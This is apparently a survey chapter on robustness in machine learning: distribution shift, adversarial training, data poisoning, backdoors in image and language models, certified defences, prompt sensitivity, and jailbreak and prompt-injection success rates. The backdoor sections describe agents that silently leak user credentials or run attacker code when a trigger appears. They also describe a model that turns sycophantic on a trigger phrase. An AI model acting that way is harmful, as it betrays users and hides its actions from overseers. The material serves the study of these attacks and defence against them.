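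Part of the drop in accuracy was a statistical artefact. Recht and colleagues had matched the new images to the old by how often people agreed with the label, but their estimates of that rate were noisy, which biased the matching. When Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this bias in 2020, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

Field datasets contain shifts that happen in actual use. WILDS, a collection that Koh and colleagues released in 2021, is the main source. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes three of its datasets:

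- iWildCam has photographs of 182 animal species from automatic cameras. The test cameras stand in different places, with other angles, lighting and vegetation.
- FMoW has satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, and both the year and the region change.
- Camelyon17 has patches of tissue that may contain a tumour, and the test patches come from a different hospital.

On Camelyon17, a standard network was about 93% accurate on tissue from its training hospitals but only about 70% accurate on tissue from a new one. The slides had been prepared and scanned differently, but the definition of a tumour was the same. Wildlife monitoring models have a similar problem when they are used on a different continent. *WildIng* (2026) tests models trained on camera-trap photographs from Africa with photographs from the United States, and finds that adding text to the input representation makes them less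 sensitive to the change in location.

### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues' stable ranking is part of a wider pattern. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data, usually after stretching the axes near 0% and 100%, the points often lie close to a straight line. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that this pattern, known as accuracy on the line, lets researchers predict a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data.

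It also gives a way to separate robustness from general skill. In 2020, Taori and colleagues defined a model's *effective robustness* as its accuracy above the trend:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the trend predicts.

Suppose a model scores 80% on familiar data, and the trend predicts 68% on the shifted data. If it scores 72%, its effective robustness is 4 points. Another model might score 90% on familiar data and 81% on shifted data, as the trend predicts. Its effective robustness is zero, yet it is the better model on the shifted data. Effective robustness is therefore more useful for judging whether a training method adds something than for choosing a model.

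By this measure, most methods added very little robustness. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often did not carry over to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but it fell far short of closing the gap.

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data does not always hold. In 2021, Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relationship on Camelyon17 and under some artificial corruptions. Shortcuts can even reverse the relationship. On data like Waterbirds, a classifier that uses only the background scores 95% on familiar images and 50% when all four combinations of bird type and background are equally common. One that uses only the bird might score 90% on both. An engineer who chose between them by accuracy on familiar images would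 then pick the one that does worse on the shifted data.

### What web-scale training explains

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, seemed to break the trend. It learned to match 400 million web images with their captions, and it classifies a picture by choosing the best-fitting description, such as "a photo of a dog". Its best version scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as a standard ResNet-101. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes ImageNet-Sketch as a strong shift in modality and style. On that dataset, CLIP scored 60.2% and the ResNet scored 25.2%.

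The reason could be the captions, the training method, the number of images or their variety. Fang and colleagues tested these explanations separately in 2022. They found that training on captions for ImageNet's own photographs made a model no more robust than training on ordinary labels did, and concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause.

That leaves open whether varied data teach a model to handle unfamiliar images or just make fewer images unfamiliar. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that LAION, a large public collection of web images and captions, already contains noise, blur and compression like those in ImageNet-C. A model trained on LAION may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already seen similar distortions.

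Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this idea twice by retraining CLIP models on parts of LAION. In 2023, they removed the images most similar to those in the test sets, and overall performance stayed high, which suggests that near-copies of the test images matter little. In 2024, they separated natural photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions. Models trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions, so examples in the right style explained a significant part of the original performance.

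The choice of "familiar" data also makes CLIP look more robust. Effective robustness is normally measured relative to accuracy on ImageNet, which CLIP was not trained on. When Shi and colleagues also took into account accuracy on data like CLIP's training data in 2023, its advantage shrank.

Li and colleagues then tried to create images that would be new even to web-trained models. They applied six strange distortions to photographs from 16 broad classes, such as covering them with unrelated image patches or rebuilding them as mosaics of other pictures. A large transformer adapted from a CLIP model scored 99.8% on the undistorted photographs and 24.6% on those with patches. Fine-tuning on the distortions raised its accuracy on the patched photographs to 67.4%, so they still contained enough information to classify most of them correctly.

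But the best of the 58 models matched or beat the best of 19 people on most of the distortions. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on such tests. The models' training data probably did not include these distortions, so coverage of the test conditions cannot fully explain their robustness. The models also tended to fail on different images from people, so their higher scores do not mean that they process images the way people do.

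Broad training helps less in specialised fields. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP does poorly on iWildCam and FMoW but improves substantially after fine-tuning on them.

### Current multimodal models

Vision-language models can fail on image changes that people would hardly notice. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open models from four families under 133 image corruption settings, which varied in type and severity. It kept the questions fixed, so the results do not cover rewording. On MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, mild glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at their highest severity.

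Most mild corruptions lowered a model's score by no more than a point, but each model's worst setting lowered it by between 26 and 34 points. An average over all 133 settings would not show this difference.

On a second test, MMMU-Pro, the worst losses were 6 to 15 points. Scores on this test depend less on the images, so the smaller losses do not show that the models are more robust there. Removing the image altogether lowered scores by 7 to 17 points on MMMU-Pro, compared with 44 to 51 on MMBench.

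These were fairly small open models. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 55 benchmarks in September 2026. Astra matched people at reading text in images and beat specialised models at detecting objects. On microscope images of tissue, however, the best system scored 23.8, compared with 57.1 for a specialised model and 82.0 for people. The systems could often find a cell nucleus but not name its type.

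Rare training data or the difficulty of the task could explain this. The benchmarks do not compare the same task on familiar and shifted images, and outsiders cannot easily tell which images are unfamiliar to these systems because the companies do not publish their training data.

### Whether adversarial robustness carries over

Some results support the expectation that a network that withstands the worst small change to an image will also cope better with fog or a new camera. In 2020, Xie and colleagues added attacked images to ordinary training and gained 7 points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that standard networks get wrong. Their method normalises clean and attacked images separately and uses only the clean settings after training, so the gain comes from using attacked images as extra training data and does not require a network that resists attacks. In 2021, Kireev and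 colleagues found that adversarial training with a carefully chosen perturbation budget improved accuracy under common corruptions, though these corruptions are also artificial.

On natural shifts, Taori and colleagues found little or no benefit. Their collection included adversarially trained networks, which mostly stayed close to the trend.

There is also evidence that adversarial fine-tuning can hurt performance. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, compared three standard CLIP models with six that other researchers had fine-tuned on adversarial images. The fine-tuned models scored lower than standard CLIP on both ImageNet-A (34.17%) and photographs of objects with misleading words attached to them (31.6%). Because the study compared two groups of models, not one model before and after tuning, other differences between the groups may account for part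 of the gap.

One explanation for the mixed results is that adversarial training can make a model rely more on a shortcut, or misleading feature, as Moayeri and colleagues showed in 2022. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) works out when this happens for a linear classifier with one reliable feature and one shortcut.

Suppose, for example, that the reliable feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the shortcut usually averages +2 and −2, with equal noise in both. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.5 can move each feature by 0.5 towards the wrong class, leaving a signal of 0.5 in the reliable feature and 1.5 in the shortcut. The shortcut was twice as strong as the reliable feature and is now three times as strong, so a model trained on the altered data relies on it even more. If the reliable feature had been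 stronger, the same attack would have made the model rely more on that feature instead.

In Wang and colleagues' analysis, training against ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce accuracy on balanced groups when the shortcut is easier to learn and nearly always agrees with the label. It can raise that accuracy when the reliable feature is easier to learn, or when the shortcut agrees with the label less often. The experiments used only synthetic data with two features. It is hard to measure how easy each feature is to learn in real photographs, so the analysis cannot yet predict whether adversarial training will help a particular image classifier under a natural shift.

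## Poisoned training data and backdoors

Someone who can alter the training data can build a weakness into the model instead of having to find one after training. Some poisoning attacks make a model worse overall, some make it wrong about one chosen input, and some plant a backdoor.

### Lowering overall accuracy

An attacker can lower a model's accuracy by mislabelling many training examples, but anyone who inspects the data may notice. A subtler attack keeps the labels correct and changes each image slightly. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, write it as one optimisation problem inside another:

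max E[ L(θ*, x, y) ], where θ* minimises the total of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the weights θ* that best fit the altered images xᵢ + δᵢ. The outer problem is to choose the changes δᵢ, within a small budget, that maximize the loss of these weights on unaltered images.

Changes to the training images can act as a shortcut. If every cat picture contains one faint pattern and every dog picture another, a network can learn the patterns and little about cats or dogs. It then fails on ordinary photographs, which have no such patterns. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that the altered images from several of these attacks are linearly separable, so even a linear classifier can sort them by class.

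Some researchers propose the attack as protection for people who publish pictures but do not want others to train models on them. This protection is fairly weak because adversarial training and simple image transformations both reduce the attack's effect.

### Making a model wrong about one input

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to misclassify a single input, for example to classify a particular photograph of a cat as a dog. This hardly affects the test score, since one extra error among 10,000 test images lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

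The poisoned examples can again have correct labels. In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues altered images of dogs until a network represented them internally almost as it represented the target, which was not a dog. A model that learns to classify these images as dogs is then likely to classify the target as a dog too.

Gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2021, manipulates the training steps instead. If the cat photograph were in the training set with the label "dog", its gradient would push the weights in a certain direction. The attacker slightly alters some real dog pictures so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. Training steps that improve the model on these pictures then also make it more likely to call the cat a dog. A person who checks the altered pictures sees correctly labeled dogs, and the cat photograph is not in the training set.

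### Backdoors and the two numbers that describe them

A backdoor affects any input that contains the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave the best-known early example, BadNets, in 2017. They trained a classifier of American road signs that worked normally but classified stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs. After they retrained the network for another task, the sticker still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average.

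*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example with a language model that answers factual questions. Users often suggest an answer, as in "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." The model normally replies that the answer is Lima, but if the question starts with the phrase "Quartz ledger", it agrees with whatever the user suggested.

*Clean accuracy* is the share of test questions without the trigger that a backdoored model answers correctly. *Attack success rate* is the share of questions with the trigger on which it does what the attacker wants, which here means accepting a wrong suggestion. In this example, clean accuracy is about 88%, the same as before poisoning, and the attack success rate is close to 100%.

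Evaluating a backdoor requires both attack success rate and clean accuracy. If the backdoor is meant to make a model agree with the user, a model that always agreed would have a perfect attack success rate, but ordinary testing would quickly expose it. A model can have high clean accuracy with or without a backdoor. The test also assumes that the tester knows the trigger, which is true of a researcher who planted it but not of a user.

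### A near-constant number of documents

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, so an attacker can post poisoned documents and wait for developers to collect them. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million tokens, which is a lot of text to get into a training set unnoticed.

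*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and some of the smaller ones got half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

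An attack counted as successful if the model's output had a perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, more than 50 points higher with the trigger than without it. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 or 500 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

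The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. They taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. For all three, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. A formula they fitted to these results implies that a hundred times as much training data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five, although they caution that other formulas could also fit.

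One plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model little direct evidence against the planted rule. Souly and colleagues also suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps with poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. When they put many poisoned examples into the same step, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total.

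The result makes poisoning look much more practical. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of a typical training set, which is over 1,600 times the share that was enough to poison their largest model.

However, gibberish is easy to plant and not very useful to an attacker. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have, and the gibberish models did not go through the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may need more data, and they do not know how well these backdoors would survive realistic later training.

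### Harmful actions and later training

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) investigated both questions. They trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a program of the attacker's choice when the trigger appeared.

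The researchers tested two triggers. One looked ordinary and could occur naturally in a user's request. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. They made 32 attempts on each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one worked.

| Parameters | Success, ordinary-looking trigger | Success, rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
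| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Later clean training hardly affected the strongest backdoor, which had a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The poisoning was also not apparent from standard tests of general ability. After the first phase of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on these tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

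Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the backdoor look more reliable than it may be on a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, a rate of 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate per attempt as low as 8%. That may still be enough for an attacker, who can benefit from a single success among many users.

The number of poisoned documents mattered much more here than in the gibberish experiment, where 250 were enough. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for a matching model trained at the full 0.1% rate, or about 500,000 documents. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a run at an intermediate rate gave 0.8%, so the small numbers are noisy. Even so, they show that one cannot assume a few hundred documents would reliably plant a harmful action that survives later training.

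Larger models may not always be more vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), poison with no hidden trigger shifted which of two options a model preferred. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the shift after later training, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. This does not contradict the earlier result, which concerns a different behaviour and different model sizes. Ordinary later training may change a model's preferences without changing how it responds to a secret trigger.

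### Poisoned models that anyone can download

Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model. An attacker can therefore fine-tune a popular one on their own poisoned data and publish the result as an improved version, without getting any data into someone else's training set.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, built agents that carry out requests normally until the system date reaches a chosen year, and then also send the user's credentials to the attacker. The 4-billion-parameter version chose the right action on 88.0% of ordinary requests, compared with 87.7% for an agent trained only on clean data. It leaked credentials on 99.6% of triggered requests and 0.3% of the others.

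Its replies to the user never mentioned the leak, whereas the original model mentioned it over 90% of the time when given the same action and its result. The agent learned this silence indirectly, because the researchers inserted the harmful action into ordinary conversations and left the replies as they were.

They then varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples over 161 training runs. The attack never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half the data, but often succeeded with about 1,000 or more. As in Souly and colleagues' work, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. But an attacker also needs enough clean data to keep the behaviour hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared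 with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

Other fine-tuning experiments needed far fewer poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a threshold for reliable success of 23 examples on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 or fewer on one with 7 billion. Souly and colleagues lowered the threshold for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 90 to 20 just by making the training steps larger. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore "near-constant" only in the sense that it stays about the same as the amount of clean data grows. It still depends on the model, the behaviour and the training settings.

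In July 2026, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear demonstrated a poisoning attack on an open-weight model. According to Digital Trends, she fine-tuned the model with ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code that let outsiders run commands on the user's machine. The attack took about an hour and cost less than $100. Digital Trends also reports that larger models were easier to compromise. This was a demonstration rather than a study, and Digital Trends gives no attack success rate, clean accuracy or number of repeated runs. It shows that ten examples can be enough in one case, which is believable given the threshold of 15, but it doesn't show how often ten would be enough.

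In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE published a similar demonstration with five open-weight models. The altered models behaved normally on other tasks but put potentially malicious code into every change they made to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

### Can retraining remove a backdoor?

Further training can weaken or nearly eliminate some of these backdoors, although some press coverage has said that they cannot be removed. Souly and colleagues trained two GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had the language-switching backdoor on examples of the opposite behaviour, German questions with English answers. With 100 examples, the attack success rate fell below 30%. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model that had learned the same behaviour during pretraining, 2,000 such examples brought the rate close to zero. They did not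 run this test on the gibberish models.

They also planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, then trained the model further on ordinary, harmless examples. After 100,000 of these examples, the backdoor had almost disappeared. This is encouraging because the ordinary examples did not target the backdoor, whereas using the German questions required the defender to know the planted behaviour.

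Retraining does not always remove backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors they had planted could survive standard safety training, and Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived three stages of clean training. Supervised training seems to remove backdoors more easily from smaller models, which may partly explain why retraining worked for Souly and colleagues.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for removing a backdoor when the defender does not know its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the original backdoor. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In other experiments, the original trigger still worked but set off the second backdoor's action instead of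 its own.

Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed most of the remaining backdoors. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5%. Backdoors were harder to erase when several were planted together, and only about 36% of these disappeared in the first step. After successful removal, a visualisation of one model's inner layers still showed traces of the original trigger, although the model no longer acted on it.

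These experiments suggest that a defender has a good chance of removing an unknown backdoor, at least from a model with 8 billion parameters, but would have trouble confirming that it was gone. Huang and colleagues could measure the success rate only because they knew the original trigger.

### Filtering the data and inspecting the model

A developer can try to remove poisoned documents before training. If the attack's success depends on how many poisoned documents remain, the filter has to catch a larger share of them when the attacker plants more. In Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to succeed. To leave only 100, a filter would have to catch 80% of the poison if the attacker planted 500 documents, but 99% if the attacker planted 10,000. Removing clean documents by mistake does less harm. If a filter removed one in a thousand,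 the developer would still have 99.9% of the clean data.

Poisoned documents that look like ordinary prose are hard to catch nearly completely. Hu and colleagues' strongest attack used documents with no odd formatting and a trigger that was not a rare string, so a search for anomalies would find little.

Another approach is to inspect the finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) states that security researchers have not yet agreed on a practical defence that works at scale.

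Pallakonda and colleagues tested four ways to catch their own backdoor, and three worked:

- A monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out. A small classifier flagged suspicious actions, and a language model then judged whether the user's request justified them. It caught every leak and wrongly stopped 1.73% of legitimate actions. All the leaks used the same command, so the test says little about how well it would catch others.
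- Making the model's word choices more random caused the backdoor to misfire without its trigger. At one setting, it did so on about 1.3% of ordinary requests, so 300 requests would reveal it about 98% of the time if the misfires were independent. The tester still has to recognise the harmful action.
- A comparison of the model's weights with those of a clean model also worked, but the tester has to train the clean model by the same method as the suspect one.

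Standard safety tests did not distinguish poisoned agents from clean ones, which is unsurprising because the tests did not contain the trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable under a formal definition. The attacker is a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client, which gives it much more power than someone who can only add poisoned data. With a secret key, the company can slightly change any input to make the classifier give any answer it chooses.

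The first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The dishonest company adds a hidden check to the classifier that looks for a valid signature in tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of a loan amount. If the check finds one, the classifier's answer changes. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to trigger this change, and cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can do this. The construction works for any classifier, but someone who inspects the program may notice the added check.

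The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a method that computes many random features of the input and then learns how to combine them. The company follows the method exactly but tampers with its random numbers. Telling these numbers from untampered ones would require an efficient solution to a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe has none. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for simple ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

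These are theorems, but they rest on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard, and the second kind covers only simple training methods. They also do not show that poisoned data can plant an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think such an attempt would probably fail, because existing statistical methods can often find traces of poisoned examples in a network.

The proof also limits what verification can do. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust networks, and someone can plant a backdoor of the second kind in them. Every input to a backdoored network then has an adversarial example, so a sound verifier cannot certify that network. If the verifier were also efficient and certified the networks without a backdoor, it would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which the proof rules out. No efficient and sound verifier could therefore certify even the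 networks without a backdoor.

A client may still be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. The client could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company followed the agreed method. The client could also add noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing, which can mask a small trigger. This requires knowing roughly how large the trigger is, because an attacker who expects the noise can choose a larger one. Further training is less promising, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature-based backdoors can survive it.

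### Proving that a few poisoned examples cannot matter

A certificate against poisoning limits the harm that poisoned examples can do, without requiring the defender to identify them. In the simplest kind, which Levine and Feizi developed in 2021, the defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote.

Suppose there are 250 models. On some image, 160 vote "cat", 60 vote "dog" and 30 vote for other labels. Each training example belongs to one part, so an attacker who alters one example can change at most one model. At worst, that model switches from "cat" to "dog", which reduces the lead of 100 votes by 2. After 49 altered examples, the vote is still at least 111 to 109. With 50 it could be a tie, so the certificate covers any change to fewer than 50 examples. In general, k altered examples cannot change the answer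 if

k < (n₁ − n₂)/2,

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the first and second labels.

The certificate allows any alteration to an example, including a wrong label or a completely different image. But if an example's content decides which part of the data it goes to, an alteration can move it to another part and so change two models, which reduces the guarantee to 24 altered examples. Splitting the data also lowers accuracy, because each model trains on so little of it. With 250 parts, CIFAR-10's 50,000 images leave only 200 for each model.

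Backdoors add a difficulty because the attacker also changes the input at the time of use. The certificate guarantees that poisoning does not change the models' answer to the image they receive. If that image contains a trigger, the models answer as clean models would, but even clean models may answer differently with the trigger than without it.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) covers changes to both the training data and the input, and combines two earlier methods. Bagging trains each model on a small random sample of the data, so most poisoned examples are missing from any one sample. RAB, a defence against backdoors, trains every model on the whole dataset but adds random noise to it. Rose and Oprea sample the data and add noise to both the sample and the input.

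| Method | Each model trains on | Permitted changes to poisoned examples | Covers a trigger in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition vote | One separate part | Any | No |
| Bagging | A small random sample | Any | No |
| RAB | All the data, with noise | Limited total size | Yes, if small |
| Rose and Oprea's method | A small random sample, with noise | Limited size for each example | Yes, if small |

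Sampling reduces the amount of noise that a certificate needs. Suppose 260 of 13,000 training images are poisoned, and each can change by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1. The whole dataset can then change by up to √260, or about 16. A random sample of 100 images contains two poisoned ones on average, which can change it by about 1.4 in total. The noise can therefore be roughly eleven times weaker, which makes the images much easier to learn from.

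Rose and Oprea tested this on telling handwritten 1s from 7s. The attacker could change the poisoned images and the test image by an ℓ2 distance of 1 but could not change labels. RAB certified practically nothing once the attacker could poison more than 0.5% of the training images, while the new method still had a certified accuracy of over 45% when the attacker could poison 2%. That is a large improvement, but the task has only two classes, and more than half of the test images still had no correct, certified answer.

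The advantage of limiting the size of each change also disappears quickly as the limit grows. On the full set of digits, when each poisoned image could change by a distance of 2 instead of 1, the new method certified little more than bagging, which allows changes of any size. A trigger can easily exceed these limits. Turning a square of 3 × 3 pixels from black to white changes an image by an ℓ2 distance of 3, so the backdoor certificate for a distance of 1 does not cover it.

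The method also takes a lot of compute. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Training that many models would be infeasible for the large language models in the pretraining experiments.

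## Language models, where the allowed changes cannot be listed

A robustness claim about images starts from a defined perturbation set, such as every picture within 8/255 of the original. Text has no natural counterpart because a language model reads a sequence of tokens, and no token lies 3% of the way from "hot" to "cold". The model does turn each token into a list of numbers, and one can define a norm ball around them, but almost none of the points in the ball correspond to a real word.

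Counting changed words works badly too. "Take the tablets with food" and "Never take the tablets with food" differ by one word and give opposite instructions. "Have something to eat when you swallow your pills" shares no words with the original and means the same thing. A limit of one changed word therefore allows a change that should alter the answer and excludes one that should not.

The set of harmless rewordings is also enormous. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four acceptable substitutes, there are about 95 trillion versions, even with the word order fixed. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) distinguishes 26 types of paraphrase, from changes in word form to changes in sentence structure, and applies them to the prompts of 120 tasks.

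Researchers describe the perturbation set in words, as "anything that means the same" for ordinary use and "anything an outsider might write" for an attack. No program can list either set or reliably check what belongs to it, so test results depend on which samples the testers drew.

### Rewording that should not matter

In 2024, Sclar and colleagues varied only the separators, capital letters and spacing in prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that they found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. This gap, called the *spread*, is the highest accuracy under any tested prompt minus the lowest. Other researchers report the standard deviation across prompts.

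Both measures can miss instability in individual answers. Suppose a model answers ten questions under three wordings and gets eight right each time, never missing the same question twice. The spread is zero, but the model answers only four of the ten correctly under all three wordings. RobustAlpacaEval, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore measures performance on the worst wording of each question. *Promptception* (2025) cites swings of up to 45% on this test, and *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) notes that even strong models did much worse under their worst prompts, which were hard to predict.

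Testing a model's consistency doesn't require knowing the right answers. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asks models for the same number in three wordings and compares the replies. It also asks which of two things is larger and then which is smaller. A model that names the same thing both times has contradicted itself, unless the two are equal.

*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) describes earlier work in which reordering the worked examples in a prompt caused large swings in accuracy, and the best order for one model often did not suit another. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found in 2023 that reordering the options in multiple-choice questions could also change scores greatly. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a relevant-sounding sentence that did not affect the answer to school maths problems, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. These experiments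 used models that are now old, so the effects may differ in size for current ones.

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. A model might answer 90% of the questions correctly under each of two prompts, but under one of them write a third of its correct answers as full sentences. A script that accepts only an exact match, such as "Paris", marks those sentences wrong and gives a score of 60%. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and attributed much of the variation to rigid scoring like this. When a language model graded the answers for meaning, the variation fell substantially and the models' ranking became more stable.

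This is a good reason to distrust the largest older gaps. It is weaker evidence about the worst case, because 12 templates are a tiny sample of possible wordings and a lenient grader could hide real differences. It also cannot explain why a model would contradict itself about which of two things is larger.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of real sensitivity. It treats the model as a function and approximates it with a Taylor expansion. If h and h′ are the numerical representations of two prompts and f is a score for some answer, then

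f(h′) − f(h) ≈ ∇f(h) · (h′ − h).

The difference is at most the length of the gradient times the distance between the two representations. Two prompts that mean the same to a reader may have representations that are far apart, and then even a moderate gradient allows a large change in the answer. The approximation is also least reliable at large distances, as it was for one-step attacks on images.

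### Hostile text

In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the developer's report on the model's tests, gives the example of an email that contains hidden instructions for an agent to forward the user's messages. The US standards agency NIST also calls this agent hijacking.

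Jailbreaking and prompt injection need different threat models. A jailbreaker chooses the whole request, sees the reply and can try again. An attacker who sends a malicious email controls only part of what the model reads and may never see what the model did with it. But the same email can go to a thousand inboxes, so an attack that rarely works on any one agent can still do harm.

### How success grows with attempts

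If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 1%, this is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. A single-attempt success rate can therefore make a system look much safer than it is against a persistent attacker.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates for an older model on a test by the security company Gray Swan. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the first attempt's rate.

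| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

One likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If an attack works 2% of the time in half of all situations and never in the other half, the average is 1% per attempt, but the success rate after a hundred attempts is only 43% and can never exceed 50%. Such differences always push the result below the formula's prediction, because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ rises more and more slowly as p increases.

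Attempts can also influence one another, so an attacker who learns from refusals may do better than the formula predicts. But AI4I (2026) found that when a model repeatedly rewrote an attack, the attack usually succeeded within the first one or two revisions, if at all.

Every system can fail even when few attacks succeed. In a spring 2025 competition, about 3% of 1.8 million attacks on AI agents succeeded, but The Decoder reports that every system tested broke its own security rules.

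### Errors by automated graders

Someone or something has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and for large tests this is usually another language model. Let a be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is

m = s · a + f · (1 − a).

If 1% of attacks succeed, and the grader correctly labels 90% of the successes but also labels 2% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true one. Repeated attempts make this worse. Even if no attack ever succeeds, the same grader has an 87% chance of reporting at least one success in a hundred attempts, assuming its errors are independent.

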